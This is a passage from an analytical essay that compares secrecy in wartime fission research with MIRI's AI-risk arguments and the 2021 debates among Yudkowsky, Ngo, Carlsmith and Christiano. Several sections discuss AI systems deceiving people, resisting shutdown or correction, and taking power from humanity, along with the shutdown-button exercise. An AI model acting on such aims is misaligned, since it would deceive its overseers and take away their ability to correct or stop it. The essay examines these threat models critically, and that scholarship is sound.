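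On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. The physicist George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and German scientists wrote to two of their ministries. According to Weart, the paper prompted official research programmes in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

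This is strong evidence for Szilard's view that publishing a single number could do harm. The number also helped his own side, since Thomson went on to lead the committee that persuaded the British government that a bomb was feasible.

### The American arrangement of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American journals still printed fission research. In February 1940 Szilard finished a paper concluding that a nuclear reactor had a strong chance of working, and asked the *Physical Review* to delay printing it.

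The reactor he had in mind needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, seemed the most practical choice. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the group's administrative patron, eventually made the same request.

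In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper arguing that a reactor could turn the common form of uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that would also undergo fission. Weart writes that Turner had described the easiest route to an atomic bomb without realising it. Szilard persuaded him to delay the paper, but on 15 June two Berkeley physicists published their observation of the first step on the same route, which they had not connected with fission.

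The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a general system. On his own initiative, he wrote to journal editors asking them to send fission papers to his committee before publication. The committee mailed the papers out for comment, released the harmless ones and restricted the rest to a small number of researchers. Breit promised authors that their papers would eventually be published with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Within weeks the physicists had imposed complete censorship on American fission research without government participation.

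The physicists, like MIRI in 2018, restricted publication before they knew how dangerous their results were. Smyth's official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, records that after the spring experiments a chain reaction was "not definitely proven", and still further from being disproven. Unlike MIRI, the physicists kept exchanging their results with qualified people at other institutions, so outside criticism continued.

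### What the silence did to the German programme

Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure for carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and concluded that it was unsuitable as a moderator. The Germans turned to heavy water, which is scarce and made with a heavier kind of hydrogen. *Piles of piles* (2020) gives this standard account, in which Bothe's error forced Germany to rely on supplies from Norway, and Allied attacks repeatedly disrupted them. If Fermi's lower figure had been published, the Germans might have questioned Bothe's.

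Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute most of this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They translated the wartime German reports and simulated Bothe's experiment with modern software. A German theorist had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8 millibarns, which physicists use to express the tendency to absorb neutrons.

| Measurement or estimate | Absorption (millibarns) |
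|---|---|
| Heisenberg's theoretical estimate for carbon, 1939 | 3.0 |
| Fermi and Anderson's unpublished figure for carbon, 1940 | 3.0 |
| Bothe's figure for carbon, 1941 | 7.5 |
| Bothe's figure for his graphite as a whole, 1941 | 9.2 |
| Modern simulation of pure carbon | 3.15 |
| Modern simulation of Bothe's graphite | about 7.7 |

Bothe's figure for the whole sample was about a fifth too high because he relied on an inaccurate pre-war value for how carbon scatters neutrons, which Fermi also used. Bothe's larger mistake was to blame carbon for absorption that came mostly from traces of boron. He had reason to, since a colleague had found no boron in similar graphite, and nobody yet understood how boron escapes when graphite burns. But the best German graphite contained more boron than any that Fermi's team considered. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, quoted in *The Beginning of the Nuclear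 Age* (2020), also thought that the graphite was impure and that Bothe had measured correctly.

Park and colleagues also think Fermi and Anderson almost certainly got their low figure through experimental errors, because their commercial graphite should have absorbed more. A repeat of the experiment in 1942 gave 4.9. Publication would thus have given the Germans a number that their leading theorist, Werner Heisenberg, had already proposed. A measurement would have carried more weight than a prediction and might have led Bothe to look for impurities sooner, but another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months anyway.

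Finding the boron did not help Germany make cleaner graphite. The Americans succeeded after a supplier found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite, in Pennsylvania. German imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940, before Fermi and Anderson made their measurement, and Germany's steel industry was short of coke of any kind. When the German Army reviewed the work in February 1942, it knew about the boron and rejected graphite because it thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. The American silence about graphite therefore probably made little difference.

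Secrecy within Germany may have done more to keep the mistake from being corrected. The Army gave research reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's finding directly.

Withholding Turner's plutonium paper is more likely to have mattered. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, estimate that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means, but that a few plutonium bombs might have been possible if a determined programme had begun by about mid-1940. Szilard stopped its publication just before that date. They also conclude that Germany never started a bomb programme and that its scientists never worked out how a bomb would function. Peierls thought the German scientists had overestimated the difficulty because they had not carefully calculated the necessary size. *Predictions of critical radii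 for reactors and bombs 1939–45* (2025) finds that Heisenberg apparently made no bomb calculation before August 1945.

The historian Mark Walker disagrees with Popp and colleagues about how hard the German scientists tried, but both sides accept that the Nazi state made no large-scale effort. Reed (2025), reviewing Walker's latest book in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, lists poor coordination, low priority and limited resources among the causes of failure. Those causes would have remained if every American paper had appeared on time. Allied silence may have contributed to the failure, but historians cannot separate its effect from those of the other causes.

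### How Britain checked a secret calculation

Frisch and Peierls (1940), two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, argued in the secret *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that a piece of nearly pure uranium-235 would explode if it exceeded a critical size, which they put at about a pound. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. Earlier discussions had assumed natural uranium, and so seemed to rule out a practical bomb.

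Frisch and Peierls noted that all the relevant theoretical data were already published, so Germany might be developing the weapon. But it was also possible that nobody there had connected it with uranium separation, so they urged the government to keep the report secret. Even a rumour of the connection, they wrote, "may set a German scientist thinking along the right lines". Bostrom later called this kind of risk an idea hazard and used the fission bomb as an example.

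They also wrote that the critical size was the only uncertainty in their argument, and that their figure for it rested on theoretical ideas nobody had positively confirmed. Separating a small amount of uranium-235 would settle the matter, and other experiments could support the conclusion sooner.

Frisch and Peierls gave the memorandum to Mark Oliphant, a physicist at Birmingham, who sent it to Henry Tizard, the head of a government committee on air warfare. Tizard asked Thomson to assemble a group to investigate. It became known as the MAUD Committee and, according to JF Ptak Science Books (2008), a bookseller's history blog, first met on 10 April 1940. Its members included James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* notes that Frisch and Peierls could not join because they were refugees, but that Thomson arranged for them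 to serve as consultants. The committee could therefore question them without having them judge their own work.

The memorandum's estimate of one pound was far too low. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) finds that the memorandum ignored how strongly uranium was known to scatter neutrons, and assumed a chance of fission twenty times the measured value. In July 1941 the MAUD Committee (1941) estimated that a bomb would need some 25 pounds of uranium-235. The memorandum's conclusion survived because an aircraft could still carry a bomb of that size, whereas a bomb needing many tons would have been useless. Because the conclusion depended so heavily on one quantity, the committee could ask how large an error it would tolerate, and judged that the remaining uncertainty was most unlikely to overturn it.

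The committee reported that it had begun with "more skepticism than belief" and had become convinced as it worked. A change of mind among qualified sceptics is better evidence than agreement among people who already held the view. The committee acknowledged that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, but it still recommended the highest priority for a project whose separation plant alone would cost about £5 million.

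The report had less effect in Washington at first. In a passage that JF Ptak Science Books quotes, Oliphant recalled that the British had sent their minutes and reports to Lyman Briggs, chairman of the American uranium committee, and were puzzled to hear almost nothing back. When Oliphant visited, he learned that Briggs had locked the papers in his safe without showing them to his committee. Review by cleared reviewers does not work if the official who receives the secret withholds it from them.

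Oliphant then spoke to other leading American scientists. Vannevar Bush, who led the American government's wartime research, had already received a draft of the report in July 1941, days after a disappointing American study, according to *The MAUD Report*, a history page from the US Department of Energy's OSTI. Compton had allowed in an earlier American assessment, *Report of the Uranium Committee*, that further results might not justify a vigorous effort, but he did not want to risk letting an enemy use fission first.

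The Americans then made their own check, and in November 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) reported that progress in separating the forms of uranium had made it urgent to determine how likely an attempt to build a uranium-235 bomb was to succeed and how destructive the bomb would be. The committee thought explosive fission might become the main factor in military action within a few years.

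### What Flerov learned from the silence

Censorship hid the results, but readers could still notice that papers had stopped appearing. In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, two young Soviet physicists, discovered that uranium sometimes splits without a neutron striking it. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* ("The Russian physicist Georgy Flerov was born in 1913"), Flerov, by 1942 a Red Army lieutenant, came across recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to resume uranium research.

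American physicists had published freely on fission until 1940, so their sudden silence needed an explanation and gave outsiders a signal. An organisation that has never published much gives no such signal when it stays silent, as the theory of disclosure would predict.

The complete lack of American reaction to the Soviet discovery was another clue. Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet project's leader Igor Kurchatov, later said it helped convince the Soviets that America was developing the bomb. JF Ptak Science Books found the remark in a book by the physicist Herbert York. Most papers attract no comment, so silence about one would normally mean very little, but this one reported a new kind of radioactivity in uranium, the element physicists were watching most closely.

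Flerov's inference was sound but not certain, because papers would also have stopped appearing if nuclear physicists had moved to other war work. Kurchatov did so in 1941, when he went to protect Soviet ships from magnetic mines. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) dates the disappearance of atomic papers to the end of 1940, and the Soviet order to resume uranium research to 28 September 1942.

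That order came after Flerov discovered the gap, but the letter may not have caused it. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, attribute the Kremlin's interest to intelligence reports, received soon after the German invasion of June 1941, that Britain and America were making massive efforts to build a fission weapon. Soviet scientists also didn't need the silence to think of a bomb, since Maslov had already asked for a military programme in his 1941 *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, despite strong criticism from leading Moscow scientists. Flerov learned from the gap in the journals that capable people abroad now took the idea seriously, but not how to build a bomb.

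### How far the comparison with AI holds

The fission case supports some of what defenders of secrecy about AI believe. A few people saw a danger that eminent colleagues dismissed, and some had good reason to fear that publishing would help others create it. As in the sharp left turn, the danger became devastating only above a threshold, so the safety of a small sample of uranium-235 was no evidence that a large one would be safe.

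Physicists could calculate the threshold for a self-sustaining reaction in uranium from measurements of harmless samples, and they could approach it gradually. In May 1942 Fermi's team built a reactor in which each generation of neutrons was 0.995 times as large as the last, just short of the 1 needed. A larger reactor reached the threshold in December. Nobody has identified a comparable quantity for the point at which an AI's abilities would outrun its alignment, and Soares has said only that he hopes to recognise the relevant thresholds when he sees them.

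Frisch and Peierls also started from published physics that their readers accepted. Their secret was a short step beyond it, so the MAUD Committee could check that step without learning a new way of thinking. The committee remarked that its approach would be likely to occur to "any capable physicist". An argument about AI that rests on years of private reflection is much harder to review. Nobody doubted that Chadwick understood neutrons, but researchers disagree about what expertise in AI catastrophe consists of, so choosing a reviewer is harder too.

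The physicists explained their reasoning to people who had to act on it. Szilard told Joliot why he wanted silence, and Frisch and Peierls gave the government their calculation along with their warning. Officials could commit money without persuading the public, which learned of the bomb only in 1945. People who want governments to halt AI development cannot rely on a few scientists with security clearance in the same way, because a halt would need the support of many countries and of voters who may not trust the same reviewers.

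## The 2021 debates over intuitions that would not transfer

In 2021 MIRI, unlike Frisch and Peierls, could not assume its readers shared the understanding behind its argument. Most of the argument was public, and MIRI's leaders tried to convey that understanding in writing.

Soares commented at length on Joe Carlsmith's report about power-seeking AI, and Carlsmith answered point by point. That autumn MIRI set up channels on Discord, a chat service, where Yudkowsky debated Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Christiano and others joined later. Soares moderated, and MIRI published lightly corrected logs, removing nothing of substance except the names of people who did not want to appear.

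### The gap between 5% and 77%

In an appendix to his report, Carlsmith reduced the case for catastrophe to three premises:

- By 2070 it will become possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how to gain power.
- Building aligned systems of this kind will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive enough to deploy.
- Misaligned systems, once deployed, will take power from humanity on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe.

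Carlsmith put the chance that all three hold at about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, each conditional on the ones before, which multiply to 77%. These are odds of 1:19 for Carlsmith and more than 3:1 for Soares, so moving a reader from Carlsmith's position to Soares's would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of over 60.

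Timelines account for little of the gap. Soares got most of his hope from the possibility that AGI will take longer than he expects. But even if Carlsmith had thought the first premise half as likely as Soares did, adopting Soares's 85% would only have raised his total from 5% to 10%. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about how hard alignment is and how people will behave when it goes wrong.

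Soares expected alignment to take longer than the time between the first team building a sufficiently capable AGI and someone deploying one, but he did not claim that it was harder than any technical problem people had ever faced. He compared hoping that alignment would be easy to hoping that new code would have no bugs. Carlsmith expected researchers to spend years working with systems advanced enough to provide relevant evidence, and to learn from limited deployments along the way. He also gave some probability to AI systems simply doing what people train them to do.

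They also disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would serve as a warning. Soares thought that few AIs would be able to do trillions of dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so a disaster small enough to learn from was unlikely. If one came, he expected civilisation not to act on it. As an example, he predicted that the coronavirus pandemic would not lead the world to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to the reaction against nuclear power after the much smaller accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Anyone can weigh these precedents, but they support different conclusions and do not obviously justify 95%.

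Soares suspected that the form of Carlsmith's argument had lowered Carlsmith's estimate. If people try to look reasonably uncertain by giving each step about even odds, a three-step argument comes out near one in eight and a six-step argument near one in 64, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. When Soares tried the six-step version, his own total fell from 77% to about 69%. Carlsmith replied that some claims do need several things to go a certain way. For example, nobody should give high odds to being hit by lightning while a shark is eating them, shortly after winning the lottery. He said the skill is in working out how many separate steps an argument has and what links them.

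Carlsmith then named some factors that might link the premises, so that someone who accepted one should expect the others. They included a sudden or concentrated jump in AI abilities, general incompetence in the world's response, and "Eliezer is right about stuff". He also offered a shorter argument, in which one estimates the probability of AGI by 2070 and then the probability that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI are right about what follows.

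This shorter argument shows how little credence a 5% estimate leaves for MIRI's general picture. If Soares's numbers would be correct given that picture, then a person who gives it a 20% chance must put the total probability of catastrophe at 15% or more, since a fifth of 77% is about 15%. Someone whose total is 5% can give the picture a chance of at most 6.5%, or about one in 15, and only if they think catastrophe is impossible when the picture is wrong. So a reader who finds Carlsmith's premises persuasive still has to decide how far to trust a small group's overall understanding.

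Soares's best guess was that Carlsmith was approaching the problem from an angle that seemed foreign to him. Carlsmith guessed that he was simply more hopeful than Soares about many separate questions, and that the differences added up. He also thought it possible that the usual way of thinking about AI systems, as rational agents pursuing goals, was somehow misguided. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022, but most of the gap remained. The written exchange shows where they differed but doesn't explain why Soares was so sure.

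### What Yudkowsky meant by consequentialism

The Discord logs contain a fuller account of the view Carlsmith was trying to rate. Ngo and Yudkowsky began by discussing whether an AI could far outperform people at intellectual work without pursuing goals in the wider world. Ngo thought so, at least for a while, and hoped such a system could help solve alignment before anyone built a more dangerous one.

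Yudkowsky disagreed because he thought hard problems share a deep structure. He compared this to a system that learns to drive red cars. It needs no training on blue cars, because whatever makes it good at driving red ones also works for blue ones. Its makers might teach it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they could not easily make a superb driver of red cars that was unable to drive blue ones. In the same way, humans evolved by chipping flint handaxes and outwitting one another. Building nuclear power plants played no part in that evolution, but the same mental abilities eventually let humans build them.

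Yudkowsky called the core of this shared structure "consequentialism". He meant that a system searches among possible actions for those that lead to a particular result, which is different from the moral theory of the same name. A cat will catch a mouse from many starting positions, so something in the cat must be selecting movements according to where they lead. A sufficiently strong search will find whatever steps lead to the result, and for many results these include deceiving people or preventing them from switching the system off.

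Soares gave a more concrete version in a reply to Carlsmith, which Rob Bensinger summarised. Suppose an engineer wants a protein that does a particular job in a molecular factory. One approach is to train a model to predict the position of every atom in a protein as accurately as possible on average. Most of the atoms are jostling in the middle of a huge molecule, and only a few at the binding site decide whether the protein does its job, so the model will spend nearly all its effort on atoms that do not matter. To design something that works, a system has to concentrate on the questions that affect the outcome, and Soares counted this as planning toward an objective.

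Carlsmith agreed that design needs some planning, but asked whether it needs the kind that leads a system to seek power. Squirrels evolved to store nuts for the winter, he argued, but they do not do everything else that might help them survive it, and an AI might design molecules in a similarly narrow way. Soares agreed that if such a method existed, using it would be the best known way to save the world, but he did not expect it to work. By this point their disagreement was fairly specific, and an experiment could have provided evidence about it, although neither proposed one.

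Ngo raised a related objection by imagining a system that only writes plans for hypothetical situations and never carries them out. Yudkowsky allowed that such a system might be somewhat safer, but thought the danger lay in the planning itself. He argued that the same planner would produce a dangerous plan if someone gave it the real situation. Ngo then asked whether training could make a planner spend 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing microscopic machines would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

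A commenter on a later essay objected that this was a loose analogy. A loaded gun is also one step away from killing someone, but a person who understands the mechanism can say which operations are dangerous. The commenter found other arguments for the same conclusion more persuasive because they described a specific failure. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky was often answering even looser proposals, so a shallow presentation did not mean the idea behind it was shallow.

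Yudkowsky's position was narrower than the analogies suggest. He thought an AI might become superhuman at formal proofs by combining a vast store of relatively shallow patterns with a deep search. He described GPT-3 as tons of memorised shallow patterns, and said it was very unlike what natural selection had built in humans. AI systems that write good proofs today are therefore little evidence against him. He expected trouble from the first systems that could perform a "pivotal act", meaning something powerful enough to protect the world from other AIs, and he knew of no such act that needed only proofs.

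### The missing homework

Ngo asked Yudkowsky to explain what proving theorems and taking over the world have in common. Yudkowsky said that he had not had much luck explaining this to anyone. He argued instead that someone who does not know what two abilities share will think them easier to separate than they are. On this view, Ngo could recognise that his estimates were biased, and adjust them, before he learned the details.

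A person who knows that further study will make them more worried should indeed become more worried now. But Ngo had only Yudkowsky's word that study would have this effect, and he pointed out a bias in the other direction, which is that people who do not know how separate abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed and gave the example of someone who knew nothing of eyes and ears and so might assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. An outsider who knows only that both biases exist cannot tell which way to adjust.

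When they met again three days later, Yudkowsky described the difficulty as one of teaching. He recalled a story by the physicist Richard Feynman about students in Brazil who could recite a rule about how light reflects from "a medium with an index" but did not realise that it applied to sunlight on water. Yudkowsky thought that people learned "consequentialism" in the same way, as a formal term, and then failed to notice it when they looked at a plan, a cat or a company. He also remembered adding three to five as a child by counting "5, 6, 7", and thinking that a clever enough method might really make the answer seven.

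He thought the remedy was practice. He believed that he had needed fewer exercises than most people because of a particular mathematical talent, and said that he did not know which exercises to give others. His own understanding had come from comparing three examples, and the general idea became clear to him only with the third. The first two were human intelligence and natural selection. The third was a story he had written about time travel, in which history had to stay consistent. The characters had aims of their own, but the need for consistency, rather than a mind, steered events. For example, the builders of the time machine died because they would otherwise have prevented the journey.

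Yudkowsky did describe one exercise. A student would repeatedly try to design an agent that lets people press its shutdown button but doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing. A teacher would show how each design fails, until the student began to see why accepting correction conflicts with being good at reaching goals. But the exercise assumes that the agent weighs outcomes by numerical values and probabilities, and Yudkowsky had found that students proposed building an agent without such numbers. To answer them, he would first have to teach why the numbers describe something that any effective agent has to do.

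This inarticulate intuition is unusually well documented. Yudkowsky tried several ways to convey it, said when they failed, and gave a reason that does not depend on the listener's bad faith. But a person with a mistaken theory could give the same reason, because to an author, people who cannot follow a confused argument look much like people who lack the background for a correct one.

Other gaps in the logs were deliberate. Yudkowsky gave "melt all GPUs" (the chips AI runs on) as an example of a pivotal act, but said the one he had in mind was different and too far outside acceptable politics to discuss. He was also reluctant to speculate in print about clever routes to AGI. In a later session, when he and Ngo discussed the chance that some unforeseen development would save the world, Yudkowsky said that if he had a figure he would probably not publish it. Ngo got him to say the chance was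 below 10%.

These omissions matter less to the central dispute than readers might suppose. Yudkowsky never said that the link between consequentialism and danger was too hazardous to explain. The difficulty was in conveying the intuitions behind it. He had been working with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, on a way to do this, but declined to bring her unfinished text into the conversation because others would not be able to follow it.

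### Ngo's request for a successful prediction

Early in the first conversation, Ngo suggested that they compare forecasts of what AI would be able to do over the next few years, but they moved on without doing so. In the session on capability gains, he asked what expected utility theory, on which Yudkowsky's account rests, had successfully predicted. In this theory, an agent assigns values to outcomes and probabilities to the ways of reaching them, and uses both to choose.

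Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was far stronger evidence than anything in economics, since natural selection had shaped humans to live on the savannah and they had also gone to the Moon. He also said the theory predicts that people want some things more than others, expect some events more than others and act accordingly. Ngo said this was too easy, and that a theory deep enough to support strong claims about the future ought to explain unexpected things that people can already check. Yudkowsky replied that the theory's predictions sound trivial because people already knew them from common sense. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which impresses nobody by predicting that people will enjoy sex, although a theory without evolution would give no reason to expect it.

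He is right that an observation can support a theory even if everyone already knew of it, provided that rival theories make it less likely. But his examples have trouble meeting this condition. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo gave a rival explanation of the leap from chimpanzees to humans. Chimpanzees had almost no culture that could accumulate across generations, so evolution barely selected them for the ability to develop technology. Once humans could pass on knowledge accurately, selection for that ability became much stronger. AI systems learn from human culture from the start, so on this account they would not make a similar leap.

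Ngo's explanation and Yudkowsky's both fit the Moon landing, so the landing does little to decide between them. They differ about the future, where Yudkowsky expects another leap of the same kind. He observed that there were only two cases of general problem-solving, natural selection and humans, and that people who refuse to theorise from two cases will rely on some unstated theory instead. That is true and explains why he used them, but it does not make two cases enough to support great confidence.

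Ngo's deeper worry was that people, himself included, overestimate how much the data favour a theory that elegantly fits what they already know. He said this had often happened to very clever people, and that advance prediction is the best protection science has found. Yudkowsky said he had lowered his confidence to allow for this. If the matter were as certain as thermodynamics, he would just tell people that they could not build the machine, and there would be no debate. He compared the situation to being lost in a forest without a map and still having to guess which way is north. He also cited the best political forecasters, who do well on murky questions without a formal theory.

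Soares thought the exchange was going in a circle. He suggested that Yudkowsky and Ngo might disagree fairly strongly about which conclusions people may draw from which observations, and that this might explain why Yudkowsky's probabilities were concentrated and Ngo's were not. This was probably the most important point they reached, because it implies that the two sides would keep disagreeing even if they shared all their evidence. The discussion then moved on to governments.

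The debates also covered Yudkowsky's record on AI. In 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training for many domains. Yudkowsky argued that abilities would generalise more, and GPT-3 generalised further than even he had claimed. But he had concentrated on AI that improves its own design, and failed to foresee that adding computing power would produce so much progress first. He called this his own mistake, caused partly by arguing with the objections his audience took seriously, and said he might be wrong about other things in a similar way. When he and Ngo returned to the subject in a further session, he credited Dario Amodei with something like an advance prediction of what GPT-3 could do.

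He also made forecasts in the logs, including a suspicion that enlarging networks like GPT-3 would not be enough to reach AGI. Developers have since combined larger networks with other kinds of training, so nobody has tested that suspicion as he stated it.

Christiano pushed hardest for forecasts that would settle some of the disagreement. He offered to bet with Yudkowsky on any topic related to AI, science or technology, and said he would take Yudkowsky's views more seriously if Yudkowsky's predictions turned out roughly as good as his own. The one suitable question they found was whether an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores.

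By Bayes' rule, that result favours Yudkowsky by at least two to one. A listener who had thought the two men equally reliable about AI progress should now lean somewhat towards him. But the question tested whether progress would be faster than Christiano thought, and Yudkowsky had already allowed that a system could excel at mathematics without dangerous goals. The result is therefore almost no evidence about consequentialism.

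### Attempts to restate the view

When an argument is hard to explain, one sign of progress is that someone else can state it in a way its holder accepts. Ngo tried to do this with Yudkowsky's argument during the conversations. He first summarized Yudkowsky as saying that alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that this predicted unconditional failure, whereas he meant that people were far off course and could still change direction. Ngo added the words "on our current trajectory", and Yudkowsky accepted the change.

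In a second attempt at a summary, Ngo described AIs that solve hard tasks by searching over many options, which makes the search difficult to confine. Soares thought the summary was good. Yudkowsky corrected one phrase, Ngo's statement that such an AI "will need to" search in a general way. He believed that very little was strictly necessary, and claimed only that the first systems people manage to build would probably work like this. So Yudkowsky's doubters could reproduce at least the outline of the argument, and his corrections mostly weakened its claims.

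Before publication, Yudkowsky asked readers not to write that any particular point was his main idea. He explained that what he says depends on where a particular listener gets stuck, so a summary of one conversation mistakes his answer to that person for the centre of his view. This is a reasonable request for accuracy, but it also makes his view harder to criticise, because anyone who refutes the part they have heard may learn that it was a reply to someone else's difficulty.

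Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, made the most thorough attempt by an outsider to interpret Yudkowsky's distinction between deep and shallow knowledge in his 2021 essay *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge*. Shallow knowledge, in his account, is knowing a pattern without understanding its cause. A diner who has enjoyed the same dish 20 times may expect to enjoy it again without knowing whether a new cook or supplier would spoil it. Deep knowledge is an understanding of what produces the pattern, so it can still apply when circumstances change. Shimi thought that it mainly tells people what cannot work. Someone who understands thermodynamics will reject every design for a perpetual motion machine, without being able to say how well a particular real engine will run.

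This makes sense of much that had frustrated Ngo. If the theory mostly rules things out, it will yield few striking forecasts, and Yudkowsky will spend his time on the flaws in other people's proposals. In comments on a draft, Yudkowsky pointed out that he had been using "deep patterns" both for a kind of human knowledge and for something he expected AGI to have. Shimi did not think he understood the second meaning well enough to write about it, so the essay largely leaves out the part that the prediction of catastrophe depends on.

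One commenter said that the debates amounted to "Trust me", because Yudkowsky told people that they could not understand without homework that he could not describe. The commenter wrote that if Einstein had announced a result in 1906 on those terms, a listener should have become only a little more confident in it. Shimi had felt the same frustration, which was partly why he wrote the essay. He believed that Yudkowsky was sincere and had been trying to share the idea for 13 years. He also thought that readers could check the deep principle by asking which successful theories it is supposed to summarise, whether people can derive those theories from it, and whether it rules out much when applied to new problems. He admitted that this would be a lot of work and did not claim to have finished it.

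Vika and colleagues' 2022 restatement of the sharp left turn was easier to examine because it separated the claims about capabilities, alignment and human intervention. But they were researchers outside MIRI, and refuting their version would not necessarily count against the one Soares had in mind.

A commenter on Soares's reply to Carlsmith found the worries about misaligned goals plausible, but could not pass an "ideological Turing test" for someone more than 95% sure of them, which would mean stating that view well enough to be mistaken for a supporter. The commenter had hoped that Soares and Carlsmith would settle how difficult it is to give an AI the right goals, and was disappointed when they agreed to disagree.

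Sympathetic readers noticed something similar. One, who had helped edit an early version of the first log, thought that the arguments were important and largely right, but that "the nature of the argument is kind of closed off". This reader meant partly that the logs explain why various proposals will fail without asking what to do next. The reader also suspected that many people in alignment research had too much at stake to accept the arguments, since their jobs and funding rest on the assumption that the problem is more tractable. Such reluctance would help explain why the view spread slowly, whether or not the view was true.

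### *AGI Ruin* and Christiano's answer

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. He explained that he had failed several times to write a well-organised version, because people have different objections and each wants theirs answered first, so he had settled for a poorly organised one. The list was much more complete than anything in the Discord logs, and readers could dispute it item by item.

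The list still appealed to private understanding. Near the end, Yudkowsky argued that alignment research needed the ability to produce such a list without prompting, and that people who had waited for him to write it had shown that they lacked this ability. Reading the list would not give it to them. A critic could therefore answer every item and still lack the ability Yudkowsky thought mattered most.

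Christiano replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed with Yudkowsky on a good deal, including that powerful AI might well deliberately and permanently take control from humanity. His general complaint was that Yudkowsky raised good considerations with fairly clear arguments, but drew conclusions much more confident than those arguments supported.

Yudkowsky stressed that people must succeed the first time they run an AI that could kill them, because they will not get another try. Christiano agreed, but denied that this prevents people from learning anything useful from weaker systems beforehand. Aircraft designers also need the first passenger flight to succeed, and they learn a great deal from models and test flights. The dispute over the sharp left turn is about whether such lessons carry over to much more capable AI. Christiano thought this was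 a matter of degree and that experiments could make progress on it. Yudkowsky thought the important problems would appear only when it was too late.

Christiano also disagreed that the list showed Yudkowsky had special ability. He thought the choice of topics reflected Yudkowsky's interests, and that others were making more careful arguments about more important difficulties. The two had discussed the subject for years and agreed on much of the danger, but they still disagreed about whether the unexplained part of Yudkowsky's case reflected insight or just his choice of emphasis.

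### When trained intuition earns trust

Psychologists have studied when to trust a judgement that its holder cannot explain. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions served them well. They tried to settle their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and found that they largely agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has learned those cues through long practice with good feedback.

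Experienced firefighters and nurses can meet both conditions, but people who forecast individual share prices or distant political events cannot, however experienced they are. Kahneman and Klein also warned that a person's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and that a professional who is skilled at some tasks may feel equally sure about others they lack skill in.

Some of Yudkowsky's intuitions meet these conditions better than others. The shutdown exercise meets them fairly well. A proposed design either gives the imaginary agent a reason to interfere with the button or does not, so a person who works through dozens of designs quickly learns which kinds fail. Someone with long practice may well see the flaw in a new proposal before they can write it down. But the skill concerns idealised agents, and the feedback does not show how closely a trained AI will resemble one.

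Forecasting the next few years of AI is an intermediate case. New models appear every few months and public tests reveal their abilities, so forecasters who write down their predictions can check them and learn from the results. Yudkowsky's comparison with political forecasters fits this case. Those forecasters may lack a formal theory, but they earned their reputation by making many forecasts that others scored. Their example supports trusting unexplained judgement, but it equally supports keeping the kind of record that Ngo and Christiano wanted.

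Nobody has had feedback on the central claim, which is about what happens when an AI becomes able to overpower the people who made it. Yudkowsky would say that this is the whole difficulty, because the first informative failure would also be the last. He may be right, but then neither he nor his critics, including the confident optimists, can have trained intuitions about that moment.

Yudkowsky's best reply is that general principles learned in one place often hold in another. An engineer can know that a new perpetual motion machine will fail without testing it, even if it has more magnets than earlier ones. A child who understands that the order of addition does not matter for apples need not test it on banknotes. If consequentialism is a principle like this, he could have learned it from humans, evolution and mathematical exercises, and could apply it correctly to machines that nobody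 has built.

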